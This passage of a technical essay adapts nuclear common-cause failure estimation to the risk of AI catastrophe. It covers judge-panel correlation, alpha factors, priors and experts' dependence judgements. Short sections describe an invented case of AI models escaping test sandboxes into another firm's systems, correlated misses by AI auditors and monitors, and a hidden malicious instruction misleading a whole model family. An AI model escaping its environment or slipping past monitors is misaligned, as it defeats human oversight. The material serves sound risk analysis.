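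Kohli summarises the dependence as an effective number of votes, using a formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Suppose n judges each make errors with probability q, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ_c. The share of judges who are wrong varies from item to item with variance

(q(1 − q) / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ_c)

For independent judges, ρ_c is zero and the second factor is 1. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as that of the real panel:

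n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ_c)

Kohli's nine judges have an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding similar judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ_c, or about 2.6. The 21 combinations of models and prompts in *SynthAVE* also amount to about 2.6 effective votes.

The formula is useful for averages and, more roughly, for majority votes. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. But the SynthAVE panel outperformed all its members, so a panel with a low effective number can still be useful.

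A many-routes argument depends on whether at least one route is open, not whether most are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the dependence between models that made the vote disappointing still left very few questions on which all of them failed.

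Replacing n with n_eff in the formula for independent routes makes the probability that all are blocked q to the power n_eff. On Kohli's data, this formula gives an estimate about 70% too high, though much closer than assuming nine independent judges. The judges' average error rate was about 0.325, and 0.325 to the power 2.18 is 0.086, so the formula predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on 86 items in 1,000, when the actual number was 51.

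The substitution fails because n_eff depends only on pairs of components. In a difficulty model, the probability that all n components fail is E[θⁿ], the average of θ to the nth power. The marginal probability and the pairwise correlation determine E[θ] and E[θ²], but not the averages of higher powers. With many components, the probability that all fail depends mostly on how often θ is very close to 1, which the pairwise correlation barely constrains.

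### Futures that differ in competence

The difficulty model can be applied to AI catastrophe by replacing inputs with possible futures and programs with routes. θ is then the probability that a route is blocked in a particular future. It might depend on the competence of governments, companies and other institutions, much like the general competence that Soares chose to link his requirements. Such competence would link the routes even if they involved different technologies and people.

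Suppose that in 80% of futures institutions are fairly competent, and the probability θ that each route is blocked is 0.9. In the other 20% they are not, and θ is 0.4. The marginal probability q that a route is blocked is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The variance of θ is 0.04, and dividing it by q(1 − q), or 0.16, gives a pairwise correlation of 0.25.

A full defeater with a probability of 0.5 also gives a q of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.25 if each route is blocked with a probability of 0.6 when the defeater is absent. The table compares the probability of catastrophe in the two cases with the probability calculated from the effective number.

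| Number of routes | Effective number | Answer using the effective number | Full defeater | Varying competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 43% | 46% | 53% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 54% | 50% | 90% |
| 50 | 3.8 | 57% | 50% | 99.6% |

The form of the dependence changes the total by about six percentage points with five routes and by forty with twenty. The effective number gives 54% for the full defeater, which is impossible because the ceiling is 50%, and for varying competence it gives an answer that is far too low.

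The example has only two levels of competence, so its arithmetic is the same as for a leaky defeater. Real competence would vary by degrees, and when the list of routes is long, the chance of avoiding all of them depends mainly on the most competent futures. If institutions in some of those futures would block each route with near certainty, those futures act almost like a full defeater. Soares's critics could therefore accept that civilisation is usually incompetent and still dispute his conclusion, if they thought a substantial minority of futures were extremely competent.

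We can't take a value for this correlation from the experiments on programs and language models. They measured mistakes on thousands of test items with known answers, whereas nobody can observe the same routes across thousands of futures. The causes of a language model's misreading a sentence also have little to do with why a government would or wouldn't stop a pathogen release. Even for language models, the figures may soon be out of date. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The experiments do show that a list of shared parts can miss strong dependence, so listing every named defeater would not make the remaining causes of blocked routes independent.

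Littlewood and Miller also showed that the link between failures can be negative. Extensive state surveillance, for example, might make a pathogen release easier to stop and a seizure of power easier to carry out. Suppose half of all futures have such surveillance, and in those the pathogen route is blocked 95% of the time and the power route 65% of the time. In the other half, these figures are reversed. Each route is still blocked 80% of the time on average, but both are blocked only about 62% of the time (0.95 × 0.65), compared with 64% if they were independent. The probability of catastrophe from at least one of these routes therefore rises from 36% to about 38%.

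## Estimating the parameters from failure records

To estimate alpha factors, nuclear analysts read reports of equipment failures, decide which failures shared a cause, and count the events that disabled one component, two components, and so on. The arithmetic takes a line or two, but classifying the failures takes much more work, and two careful analysts can classify them differently.

### From plant report to count

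In 1998, both emergency diesel generators at an American nuclear plant failed to start because of faulty relays. Ma, Schroeder and Smith (2018), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, list the event among examples from the database of common-cause failures that the Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. Such events come from two kinds of document: the reports that plants send to the NRC about plant and system events, and separate records of component failures. According to Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh (1998), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations*, an event must meet four criteria to enter the database:

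- Two or more components failed or were degraded. A defect found in an inspection counts if it would have made the component fail when needed.
- The failures came close enough together to put the equipment's safety task in doubt.
- They had a single cause and a single coupling mechanism.
- The fault lay inside the component's boundary, as the analysts define it. If a generator stops because its storage tank is empty, the answer depends on whether the tank counts as part of the generator.

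An analyst then codes the cause and the coupling factor. The database has 11 coupling factors and 16 cause codes, which fall into five groups (component, design, environment, human and other). The relay event is in the component group. The cause alone doesn't determine the coupling factor. Wishart and colleagues note that in 434 events from 1997 to 2020, each cause usually occurred with several coupling factors, and each coupling factor with several causes.

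The analyst next decides how many components the event disabled. This involves scoring, from 0 to 1, how badly each component was degraded, whether the failures were close enough in time, and how likely they were to have shared a cause. Together the scores give the impact vector, the weights that the event adds to the counts of single failures, double failures and so on.

The relay event has an impact vector of 1.8 and 0.1, so it adds 1.8 to the single failures and 0.1 to the double failures. These weights are consistent with both generators having failed completely, with a 10% chance that the failures were a single common-cause event. With a probability of 0.9 the record describes two single failures, which contributes 1.8, and with a probability of 0.1 it describes one double failure. Two generators failed in either case, and the weights preserve that total (1.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 2). Another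 event in the same list, loose connections on a plant's two battery chargers, has weights of 1.45 and 0.025. These add up to 1.5 charger failures (1.45 + 2 × 0.025), as they would if one charger had failed and the other was half degraded. When there was no doubt about an event, as when four drain valves at one plant were all unable to close in 2001, the analysts put the full weight on a failure of all four.

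Two analysts check that each event is classified and coded correctly, a risk analyst reviews the results, and an expert from outside the laboratory makes a final review. These reviews can catch a misread report, but Marshall and colleagues still count the analysts' interpretation as a source of uncertainty. They say the uncertainty usually arises because the original report left out facts, which reviewers can't supply.

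### The estimators

Let n_k be the sum of all the weights for events that disabled exactly k components. For a group of m components, the estimate of each alpha factor is its share of the total:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

For two components, β is the share of component failures, so each double event counts twice:

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

In an invented data set, the records for pairs of generators contain 46 clear single failures, 2 clear double failures and 1 ambiguous event like the one with the relays. The table shows the estimates under three readings of the ambiguous event.

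| Reading of the ambiguous event | n₁ | n₂ | α₂ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate failures | 48 | 2 | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| 10% chance of a shared cause | 47.8 | 2.1 | 4.2% | 8.1% |
| One shared failure | 46 | 3 | 6.1% | 11.5% |

Every row has 52 failed generators. Interpreting a single event differently is enough to raise β by half, because there are so few double failures.

### Starting from a prior

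Failures of a whole group of four are so rare that a plant's own records will usually contain none, and the formula would then put α₄ at zero. Analysts avoid this by Bayesian updating. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believed about the alpha factors before seeing the plant's records, and combine it with the counts. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each alpha factor a weight that acts like a number of events already seen. If a_k is the prior weight for events of size k, A is the sum of the weights, and N is the number of new events, the updated average is

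α_k = (a_k + n_k) / (A + N)

For groups of four, the generic prior in the NRC's NUREG/CR-5485 has weights of 24.7, 0.554, 0.263 and 0.484. They sum to about 26, so the prior counts as much as 26 observed events, with total failures making up about half an event. Dividing each weight by the sum gives the generic alpha factors for four pumps, which are also the estimates for an analyst with no records. The next table shows α₄ for different records, and the share of a pump's failures that would then come from events that disable all four.

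| New records | α₄ | Share of pump failures from total failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| One total failure | 5.5% | 18.2% |
| 100 single failures | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 100 single failures and one total failure | 1.2% | 4.5% |

One total failure almost triples the estimate of α₄, because the prior for α₄ is wide. Its standard deviation is 0.026, which is larger than its mean of 0.0186.

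When the records contain no events of some size, the estimate for that size depends heavily on the prior's weight. Troffaes and Kelly (2011), in *Modelling Common-Cause Failures Under Severe Prior Uncertainty*, give an example with 35 single failures, one double failure and nothing larger, and a prior that puts α₄ at 0.005. If the prior counts for one event, the updated α₄ is about 0.00014. If it counts for 100 events, the updated α₄ is about 0.0037, or 27 times as high. Choosing a noninformative prior doesn't solve the problem, because Troffaes and Kelly point out that there are several and they lead to different answers.

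*A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) replaces the single prior with a set of priors, adapting a model by the statistician Peter Walley. Each prior gives its own estimate, so the analyst reports a range. Suppose the analyst assumes nothing about α₄ in advance, so that its prior average could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and gives the prior the weight of two events. The estimate of α₄ then ranges from 0 to 100% before any events, and from 0 to 2/38, or 5.3%, after the 36 events in the example. A single prior would hide this narrowing, because it gives only one average before the events and one after.

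### Borrowing events from other plants

Few plants have had enough shared failures to estimate the parameters from their own records, so analysts pool the records of many plants. Several countries also share records through the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange. Pandey's *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data*, a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, combines records with an "empirical Bayes" method. It sets the prior from the variation between plants or component groups, then updates it with each one's own records. A plant with long records gets an estimate close to the one its own data would give, while a plant with few records gets one closer to the average.

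Pooling failure records across plants assumes that an event at one plant could have happened at another. In 2005, grass blocked the screens on one plant's cooling-water intake. An analyst studying a plant with a different intake has to decide whether to keep that event, drop it or give it a lower weight. Marshall and colleagues recommend that analysts check that the individual events behind a published estimate are relevant before using it.

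Groups also differ in size. Suppose a shared cause disabled two pumps out of four, and the analyst wants to know what it would have done in a plant with only two. There are six ways to choose two of the four pumps. One contains both failed pumps, four contain one of them, and one contains neither. The event therefore counts as 1/6 of a double failure and 4/6 of a single failure, and the remaining 1/6 counts as no failure. This assumes only that the cause was equally likely to reach each pump.

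Applying records from a small group to a larger one is harder. If a cause disabled both pumps in a pair, nobody knows what it would have done to two more. Analysts assume that it would have disabled each extra pump with probability ρ, as a nonlethal shock would. With ρ = 0.85, the pair's failure counts as a failure of all four with a weight of 0.85², or 0.72. With ρ = 0.5, the weight is 0.25, about a third as much. The NRC's analysts first used 0.85, then judged it very conservative and switched to 0.5 in their 2003 update.

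The change coincided with a sharp fall in the published priors. This table shows some of the averages that Ma and colleagues collected in 2018.

| Source of the prior | Years of data | α₂, groups of two | α₄, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG/CR-5485 | 1980–1995 | 4.7% | 1.86% |
| 2003 update | 1985–2003 | 3.1% | 0.37% |
| 2005 update | 1991–2005 | 4.1% | 0.46% |
| 2007 update | 1991–2007 | 2.6% | 0.30% |
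| 2010 white paper | 1995–2005 | 1.8% | 0.38% |

Between the first two rows, α₄ fell by 80% and α₂ by only 34%. Newer data explain part of the fall, since the 2003 update left out the early 1980s, when common-cause failures were especially frequent. But the pattern also fits a lower ρ, which should affect large groups more than pairs, so some of the apparent improvement in safety probably came from the new assumption. The 2010 white paper instead converted only events that disabled part of a group, and estimated total failures by fitting a curve across group sizes.

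Analysts can also use the wrong prior by mistake. The 2007 update and several later ones printed the 2007 prior, but Ma and colleagues found that the software was still using the 2005 prior, in which α₄ is more than 50% higher.

### Testing the estimators on simulated failures

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind real failure records, so those records can't show which estimator comes closest to the truth. In *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, Kelly and Hemphill (1988) therefore simulated the failures. They chose the true rates, generated sparse records from dissimilar plants, and applied each estimator to the same records. They varied how often shocks occurred, how many were lethal, how likely a component was to fail in a shock, how often components failed independently, and how long the plants had run.

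The beta-factor estimates were conservative, in some cases too high by several orders of magnitude. The binomial failure rate model did best when the true probabilities were extremely small. It can use double failures to infer how often larger ones should occur, so the records don't need to include a total failure. But Kelly and Hemphill found that it could underestimate the true probabilities when the failures did not follow the binomial pattern.

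The model also has a problem when the only shared failures on record are double ones, which is common. Its standard estimate of ρ is then zero, which would mean that shocks never disable anything. Kelly and Hemphill treated such estimates as unusable.

The "basic parameter" estimator was the simplest method, and it worked best when the records contained at least one event of each size. It divides the number of events of size k by the total operating time and by the number of sets of k components, so it gives zero for any size with no recorded events. Kelly and Hemphill therefore tested versions that add 0.5 or 0.175 to each count. For a size with no recorded events, adding 0.5 gives an estimate almost three times as high as adding 0.175, and that ratio comes entirely from the choice of number.

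The multiple Greek letter method gave the same results as the basic parameter method when all the groups were the same size. A more elaborate model adds no information to the same few events. It can fill gaps in the data only by assuming a pattern, as the binomial model does, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

### Fewer failures and finer categories

Common-cause failures have become rarer in American plants, according to the industry-wide annual averages in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

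| Period | Common-cause events per year | Events per year that disabled a whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The laboratory updates its parameters every five years from the latest fifteen years of data. The current set uses data from 2006 to 2020, and the laboratory planned to start work in 2026 on the next set, which uses data from 2011 to 2025. The next set leaves out 2006 to 2010, when common-cause failures were more frequent than in the following decade, so the estimates will depend more on the prior unless the trend has reversed. Ma and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that the laboratory may need a new method to keep the estimates meaningful.

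Analysts are also dividing the shrinking data more finely, because different equipment fails in different ways. In *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023) replaced the single generic prior with five, for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. The new averages for pumps and generators are about 40 to 70% below the generic ones, while those for valves are 20 to 100% above. The averages for strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water, are two to three times higher. The gaps usually narrow once analysts add each component's own records. The 2026 update will use these priors. Anyone who still used the generic average for a pump would probably overstate the risk.

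Another approach, the causal alpha-factor method, divides the records into five cause groups and calculates a separate α_k from the failures in each. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the overall α₂ is 0.0107, but it is 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes. These three can all exceed the overall α₂ because it is an average weighted by each group's share of the failures, and most failures must come from groups with a low α₂.

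These figures help when someone already knows the cause of a failure. For example, when the NRC grades how serious a plant's lapses are, and poor maintenance made a pump fail, the relevant α₂ is the one for human causes, which is almost twice the average. But Wishart and colleagues explain that an analyst can't use the figures directly in a baseline model of a plant, because the model represents a pump's failure to start but not the cause. The analyst would have to average the causal factors over all the causes, which gives the ordinary alpha factor.

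The same holds for routes to AI catastrophe. If we know that regulation blocked one route, the relevant figure is how often regulation also blocks the others. If we don't yet know what will block a route, the probability that some route leads to catastrophe depends on the average of that figure over all possible causes.

Coding the causes is also difficult. The database allows only one cause per failure, usually the most immediate one. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example in which a pump fails because of high humidity. The humidity came from a steam leak and reached the controls because a maintenance crew had not sealed the cabinet. The coder can enter "environment" for the leak or "human" for the crew's mistake, but not both. The database also holds separate records for a common-cause event and for each failure in it, and these don't always agree. For one event, the main record lists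 the cause as staff not following a procedure, while both individual records list it as the procedure itself.

Dividing the data by cause leaves very few events in some categories. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning that the 95th percentile is more than 20 times the median. For 5% of them, the error factor is above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would exclude every estimate with an error factor above 20 and use another approach, such as expert judgement, where a model still requires an estimate. In the 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues prefer the component-specific priors to the causal factors for now.

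Some causes may not belong in these counts. Extreme environmental stress, such as a sudden mass of debris in the cooling water, has an α₂ of about 0.22, roughly ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues argue that such failures aren't random, because they follow directly from an event the analyst can name and put in the fault tree. They would give the event its own probability in the tree and exclude the failures from the alpha factors.

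### AI incidents as failure records

Companies and researchers already report some incidents in which AI systems evade their safeguards. Those reports could eventually support a database like the nuclear one, at least for safeguards. In an invented case, two AI companies hire the same contractor to test their models' hacking skills. A month apart, each announces that its model got out of the test environment and into another firm's computers.

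The contractor is an obvious candidate for a coupling factor, since one mistake in its test setup could have let both models out. But the models may have found different weaknesses. An analyst who put the probability of a shared cause at 0.5 would assign the pair an impact vector of 1.0 and 0.5, by the same arithmetic as for the relays.

To turn that vector into an alpha factor, the analyst also needs to know how often a single safeguard fails alone. Nuclear plants routinely report such failures. An AI company might fix one without reporting it, and if only double failures become public, α₂ will be far too high. Even the nuclear database may have a mild form of this bias. Among failures of unknown cause, it lists two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues suspect that analysts work harder to find the cause when several components fail together.

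*Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) describes the partial alpha factor model. For each coupling factor, the denominator is the number of failures that could have spread through it, whether or not they did. The contractor's records would therefore have to include every escape from one of its tests that could have had the same cause as an escape at another client, even if it affected only one company.

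Each of the two test environments also contained a different model, so they were not backups for each other. They are more like similar pumps at two reactors than two pumps at one. A better group would be several safeguards around the same model, such as its training to refuse harmful requests, a filter on its outputs and the isolation of the computer it runs on. Records of how often one trick defeats two or three of these safeguards could give usable alpha factors for the case where every safeguard must fail.

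Failure records for AI would not give alpha factors for routes. A route counts as a failed component when something blocks it, and an AI system's escape from a test doesn't block any route. If anything, it suggests that one route is more likely to be open. A year without a catastrophe doesn't show that a route is blocked either, because an open route may take decades to lead to one. Failed attempts are slightly more informative. If someone tries to make a pathogen with an AI system's help and the system refuses, a safeguard has worked once on one route. The record still wouldn't show whether that safeguard, or anything else, had blocked the routes through loss of control or a seizure of power.

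For routes, every n_k is zero, so the updating formula returns the analyst's prior unchanged, and Walley's method leaves α₄ anywhere between 0 and 100%. Waiting would not help much, because there is only one group of routes and it will produce at most one complete record.

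## Setting the parameters without failure records

Engineers often need a common-cause parameter for equipment that has rarely failed or that nobody has built yet. Generic priors help with familiar components such as pumps and valves, but a new design may not resemble anything in the records. In NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC accepts that estimates without operating data are subjective, and it expects analysts to carry the uncertainty through to the final result.

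The two pumps each fail once in a hundred demands. An analyst who can only place β between 0.02 and 0.2 should report that the probability of both failing is between about 0.0003 and 0.002. Reporting only 0.0011, the result for a β of 0.1, would hide a sevenfold range. For five routes that are each blocked 80% of the time, a β between 0.1 and 0.9 gives a probability of catastrophe between 28% and 65%.

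### Cause-defence matrices

A cause-defence matrix helps analysts organise their judgement. The rows list causes that could disable several components, the columns list defences, and each entry records how well that defence works against that cause. This example, for two pumps, is illustrative.

| Shared cause | Separate rooms | Separate crews | Different manufacturers | Maintenance a month apart |
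|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | strong | none | weak | none |
| Error in the calibration procedure | none | weak | strong | strong |
| Flaw in the pump's design | none | none | strong | weak |

Separate crews are a weak defence against a bad procedure because both crews follow it. Pumps from different manufacturers would need different procedures, so an error in one would probably affect only one pump.

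The analyst marks the plant's defences and looks for rows without a strong one. Suppose the pumps are identical and are maintained on the same day, but have separate rooms and crews. The analyst can give less weight to floods in other plants' records, but has no reason to discount procedural errors or design flaws. The matrix doesn't produce a value of β, because somebody still has to decide how much a "weak" defence is worth.

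If the components are routes to AI catastrophe, a defence is anything that would keep a route open despite a defeater. For example, the pathogen route requires less AI ability, which would protect it from some plateaus in that ability.

### The IEC 61508 checklist

A checklist goes one step further and turns the judgements into a number. Annex D of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) contains a checklist for hardware. The analyst answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence:

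- physical separation of the channels (the redundant sets of equipment)
- diversity of design
- simplicity and maturity of the design
- analysis of possible failures and feedback from past ones
- procedures and the human interface
- training and safety culture
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

Each favourable answer earns points, and a higher total gives a lower β. Ghanem and Al-Bander put the resulting β at roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. The standard uses one β for dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics detect and another for those they miss. Frequent diagnostics can reveal the first failure in time for someone to act before the same cause disables the second channel.

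*BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, a related checklist, includes concrete questions, such as whether all signal cables are separate at all positions and whether different people developed the diverse channels from separate requirements without communicating.

A forerunner of the IEC method, published by R. A. Humphreys in 1987, has simpler arithmetic. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reproduces it with slight recalculations. The analyst grades the system in eight categories from A (poor) to E (ideal). Each grade carries a number of points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. Points count against the system in this method, so the worst grade in every category gives a β of 0.3 and the best grade in every category gives 0.001.

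Suppose two identical controllers share a cabinet. The analyst gives them an A for diversity (1,800 points), an A for separation (2,400) and a C in each of the other six categories (641 combined). The table shows how β changes if the plant makes two improvements in turn.

| System | Points | β |
|---|---|---|
| Identical controllers in one cabinet | 4,841 | 9.5% |
| Controllers moved apart (separation rises to C) | 2,580 | 5.1% |
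| One also replaced with a different design (diversity rises to D) | 805 | 1.6% |

If each controller fails once in a hundred demands, the two improvements together cut the probability that both fail from about 0.0010 to 0.00026.

### What validates the scores

Reliability engineers judged the weight of each category in Humphreys's method, and Humphreys then set the ends of the scale to match values of β in the literature. The scale therefore has some basis in experience, but where a particular system sits on it depends on the weights and the grades. The points drop by a factor of about four with each full letter grade, so two analysts who disagree by one grade in an important category can get quite different estimates.

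The estimate of β also depends on how the judgements are combined. Another method from 1987, by B. D. Johnston, scores 19 defences between 0 and 1, with lower scores for stronger defences, and multiplies the scores together. Shorthill and colleagues point out that one strong defence can then outweigh 18 weak ones. If 18 defences score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, β is only about 0.083. Humphreys's method adds points instead, so if seven of its eight categories have the worst grade, β is at least about 0.24 even when the eighth has the best.

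*A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) identified 20 versions of the beta-factor model. Nine of them obtain β from experts' assessments of a system's defences and need no failure records. This makes them usable for new equipment, but it also means their estimates may go a long time without being checked against records.

Engineers in the Norwegian petroleum industry have made that comparison possible. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) present values of β and equipment-specific checklists drawn from operating experience. The research covered about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities, and its values of β were higher than those in many data sources. A checklist scaled to the older, lower values would probably underestimate β too. PDS Forum's *PDS Data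 Handbook* (2021) also lists new values of β among its main changes since 2013.

A checklist for routes could copy the form of these methods, with questions about shared technology or institutions instead of cables. It might help people compare two lists of routes consistently. But nobody has observed values of β for routes, so there would be no data for setting the highest and lowest values on the scale.

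### Identical software in reactor controls

Nuclear analysts face a similar problem with digital controls. Software fails when particular conditions trigger an existing defect, rather than by wearing out, so two copies of one program with exactly the same inputs and internal state should fail together. Such failures are too rare in reactor controls for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them, and IEC 61508 mainly recommends ways to prevent or control software failures instead of quantifying them.

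Shorthill and colleagues adapted Humphreys's method to estimate β. They replaced physical separation with the similarity of the programs' inputs, because moving a computer to another room changes nothing if it still receives the same signals. They gave the most weight to input similarity and software diversity, and raised the maximum β from 0.3 to 0.999 because they expected shared failures to dominate when every channel runs the same program.

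They applied the method to a system that automatically shuts down a reactor. The system has four divisions, each with two identical processors that compare sensor readings with safety limits. For the software on all eight processors, the grades add up to 42,918 points out of a possible 99,900. Dividing by 100,000 gives a β of 0.429. Three grades account for 98% of the points: an A for diversity, because the software is identical, an A+ (slightly better than A) for input similarity, because each division has its own sensors, and an A for how well engineers understand the system.

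The ordinary beta-factor model allows each component only one group. Shorthill and colleagues use a modified version in which a processor can belong to several groups, each with its own β. The two processors in a division also form a group, with a β of 0.568. Each processor's software fails with a probability of about 0.000187, and the model divides those failures as follows:

- 42.9% disable all eight processors.
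- 56.8% disable both processors in one division.
- 0.3% disable one processor alone.

These percentages depend heavily on individual grades. Lowering the input grade from A+ to A raises β from 0.429 to 0.568. Raising the grade for understanding from A to B instead lowers β to 0.363. The 0.000187 comes from another model, which uses Bayesian methods and human reliability analysis, so it doesn't come from counting failures either.

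Shorthill and colleagues note that shared failures outweigh individual ones in their results, as they had assumed for a system with much redundancy and little diversity. This agreement doesn't test the method, because they chose the weights and the range of β with that assumption in mind.

Processors that run identical software on identical inputs should fail alone less often than processors whose inputs differ, but in one case the model gives the opposite result. A second set of processors votes on the first set's output, and all the processors in the second set run the same software on the same inputs. The model puts them in a single group with a β of 0.568, so 43% of their software failures are individual. For the first set, whose inputs differ between divisions, the figure is only 0.3%. This happens because the model adds a separate β for every group, and the first set belongs to two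 kinds of group while the second belongs to one.

### An AI auditor and the system it audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander study AI systems that audit other AI systems. They treat the auditor and the audited system as redundant components, since a fault escapes only if both miss it. β is the share of the auditor's misses that are common-mode, meaning that both systems miss the same fault because of something they have in common.

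Let c be the probability of a common-mode miss, and r the probability that a reviewer misses the fault for reasons of its own when there is none. The exact formula for routes and a full defeater then gives the probability that all n reviewers miss the fault, counting the audited system as the first:

c + (1 − c)rⁿ

Adding reviewers of the same kind shrinks only the second term. The table uses Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that a single reviewer misses 10% of faults.

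| Reviewers | β | One reviewer misses | Two miss | Three miss | Limit for many reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family | 0.90 | 10% | 9.01% | 9.00% | 9.0% |
| Different families and vendors | 0.46 | 10% | 4.91% | 4.62% | 4.6% |
| Different vendors plus a fixed rule checker | 0.05 | 10% | 1.41% | 0.59% | 0.5% |
| Fully independent | 0 | 10% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0% |

With a β of 0.90, no number of extra auditors from the same family can reduce escapes below 9%, whereas one fully independent auditor would reduce them to 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that such an auditor is an ideal. None of their grades of independence amounts to full independence for faults that a fixed rule can't settle.

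Their best-known figure concerns an AI agent that checks a company's purchase orders against invoices and delivery receipts. An internal team audits it with a second agent from the same model family. If the first agent has missed a fault, the second catches it 9.9% of the time, and the team reports a caught fault with probability 0.6. The audit therefore reveals 5.9% of the missed faults. That figure covers only faults that leave a trace in the provider's logs, which make up two of the four classes they considered. The audit finds none of the faults in the other two classes, whatever the value of β.

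Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the values of β (0.90) and the reporting probability (0.6) rather than measuring them. The second agent's catch rate is close to 1 − β, so the 5.9% is approximately 0.6 × (1 − 0.90), and the model adds almost nothing to the two assumptions. When they varied β from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

The 0.46 has a stronger basis, because it comes from Kohli's panel of nine language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander used the panel's effective size of about two votes to calculate the correlation between pairs of judges, then converted that into β. However, they explain that a pairwise correlation sets only a maximum for c, which could be anywhere from zero to 4.6% with the same correlation. If some faults are harder to catch than others and there are no common-mode misses, two reviewers would still both miss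 4.94% of faults, but nine would all miss only 0.94%, instead of 4.64%.

Kohli's results allow a rough check of the common-cause model. If a single common cause explained the correlation between the nine judges' errors, c would be about 0.158, and all nine would have been wrong on about 158 items in 1,000. Kohli found 51, so the model overstates the floor for that panel by a factor of at least three.

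Even a large panel of models may miss some share of faults, since one malicious instruction hidden in a document might mislead every model in a family. Engineers could measure that share by planting known faults and counting how many get past panels of different sizes.

### Asking experts about dependence

Where no measurement is possible, someone has to ask experts how strongly the components depend on one another. One way is to ask for a correlation. Another is to ask for a conditional probability: "If this route is blocked, how likely is that one to be blocked?" For two routes that are equally likely to be blocked, either answer can be calculated from the other:

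P(second blocked given first blocked) = q + (1 − q) × correlation

The table gives the conditional probabilities for two routes that are each open 20% of the time.

| Correlation | Second blocked, if the first is blocked | Second open, if the first is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% |

A conditional probability is easier to interpret than a correlation because it refers to something that could happen. Few people clearly understand what a correlation of 0.25 between two one-off events means, but people can consider whether finding one route open should double their estimate of the probability that the other is open.

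The conditional question about open routes is more useful for estimating the correlation than the one about blocked routes. An expert who believes the correlation is 0.25 should answer 85% to the question about blocked routes. Answering 82% instead, an error few people would notice, implies a correlation of 0.1. The same three-point error on the question about open routes changes the correlation by less than 0.04. When routes are usually blocked, finding one open is more surprising than finding one blocked, so it should change the expert's answer more.

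An expert can also give an impossible correlation without realizing it. If one route is open half the time and another a tenth of the time, the correlation between them can't exceed a third, even if the second is never open without the first, so an estimate of 0.5 must be wrong. Conditional probabilities also have limits, but these are easier to explain. Because the second route is open only 10% of the time, it can be open in at most a fifth of the cases in which the first is.

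Asking conditional questions in both directions provides a further check. Suppose the expert gives the first route a 50% probability of being open and the second 10%, and says that the second would be open with a probability of 16% if the first were. The probability that both are open is then 8%, so the first must be open in 80% of the cases in which the second is. If the expert puts that last figure at 60%, at least one of the estimates has to change.

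The wording "if this route is blocked" may lead the expert to imagine a particular cause. An expert who imagines better biosecurity blocking a pathogen release will see no reason to change their estimate for loss of control, while one who imagines a plateau in AI progress will conclude that every route is blocked. The calculation needs an average over all the possible causes, so a better question would say that the expert has learned that the route is blocked but not why.

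Asking about pairs of routes isn't enough to determine the total probability of catastrophe when there are more than two routes, as the examples with three routes showed. The alternative is to ask for a chain of conditional probabilities, in which the expert estimates the chance that each route is blocked, assuming that all the earlier ones are. Suppose the answers for five routes are 80%, 84%, 87%, 89% and 90%. Multiplying them gives a 47% probability that all are blocked, so the probability of catastrophe is 53%. If the last four answers were each three points lower, it would be 59%. The later questions are also harder to answer. By the fifth, the expert has to imagine a future in which four separate dangers have failed to materialise for unknown reasons.

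### The general factor of doom

Asking many forecasters about each route and calculating how their estimates correlate across routes may not avoid these questions, because a correlation could reflect the forecasters' outlook instead of a link between the routes.

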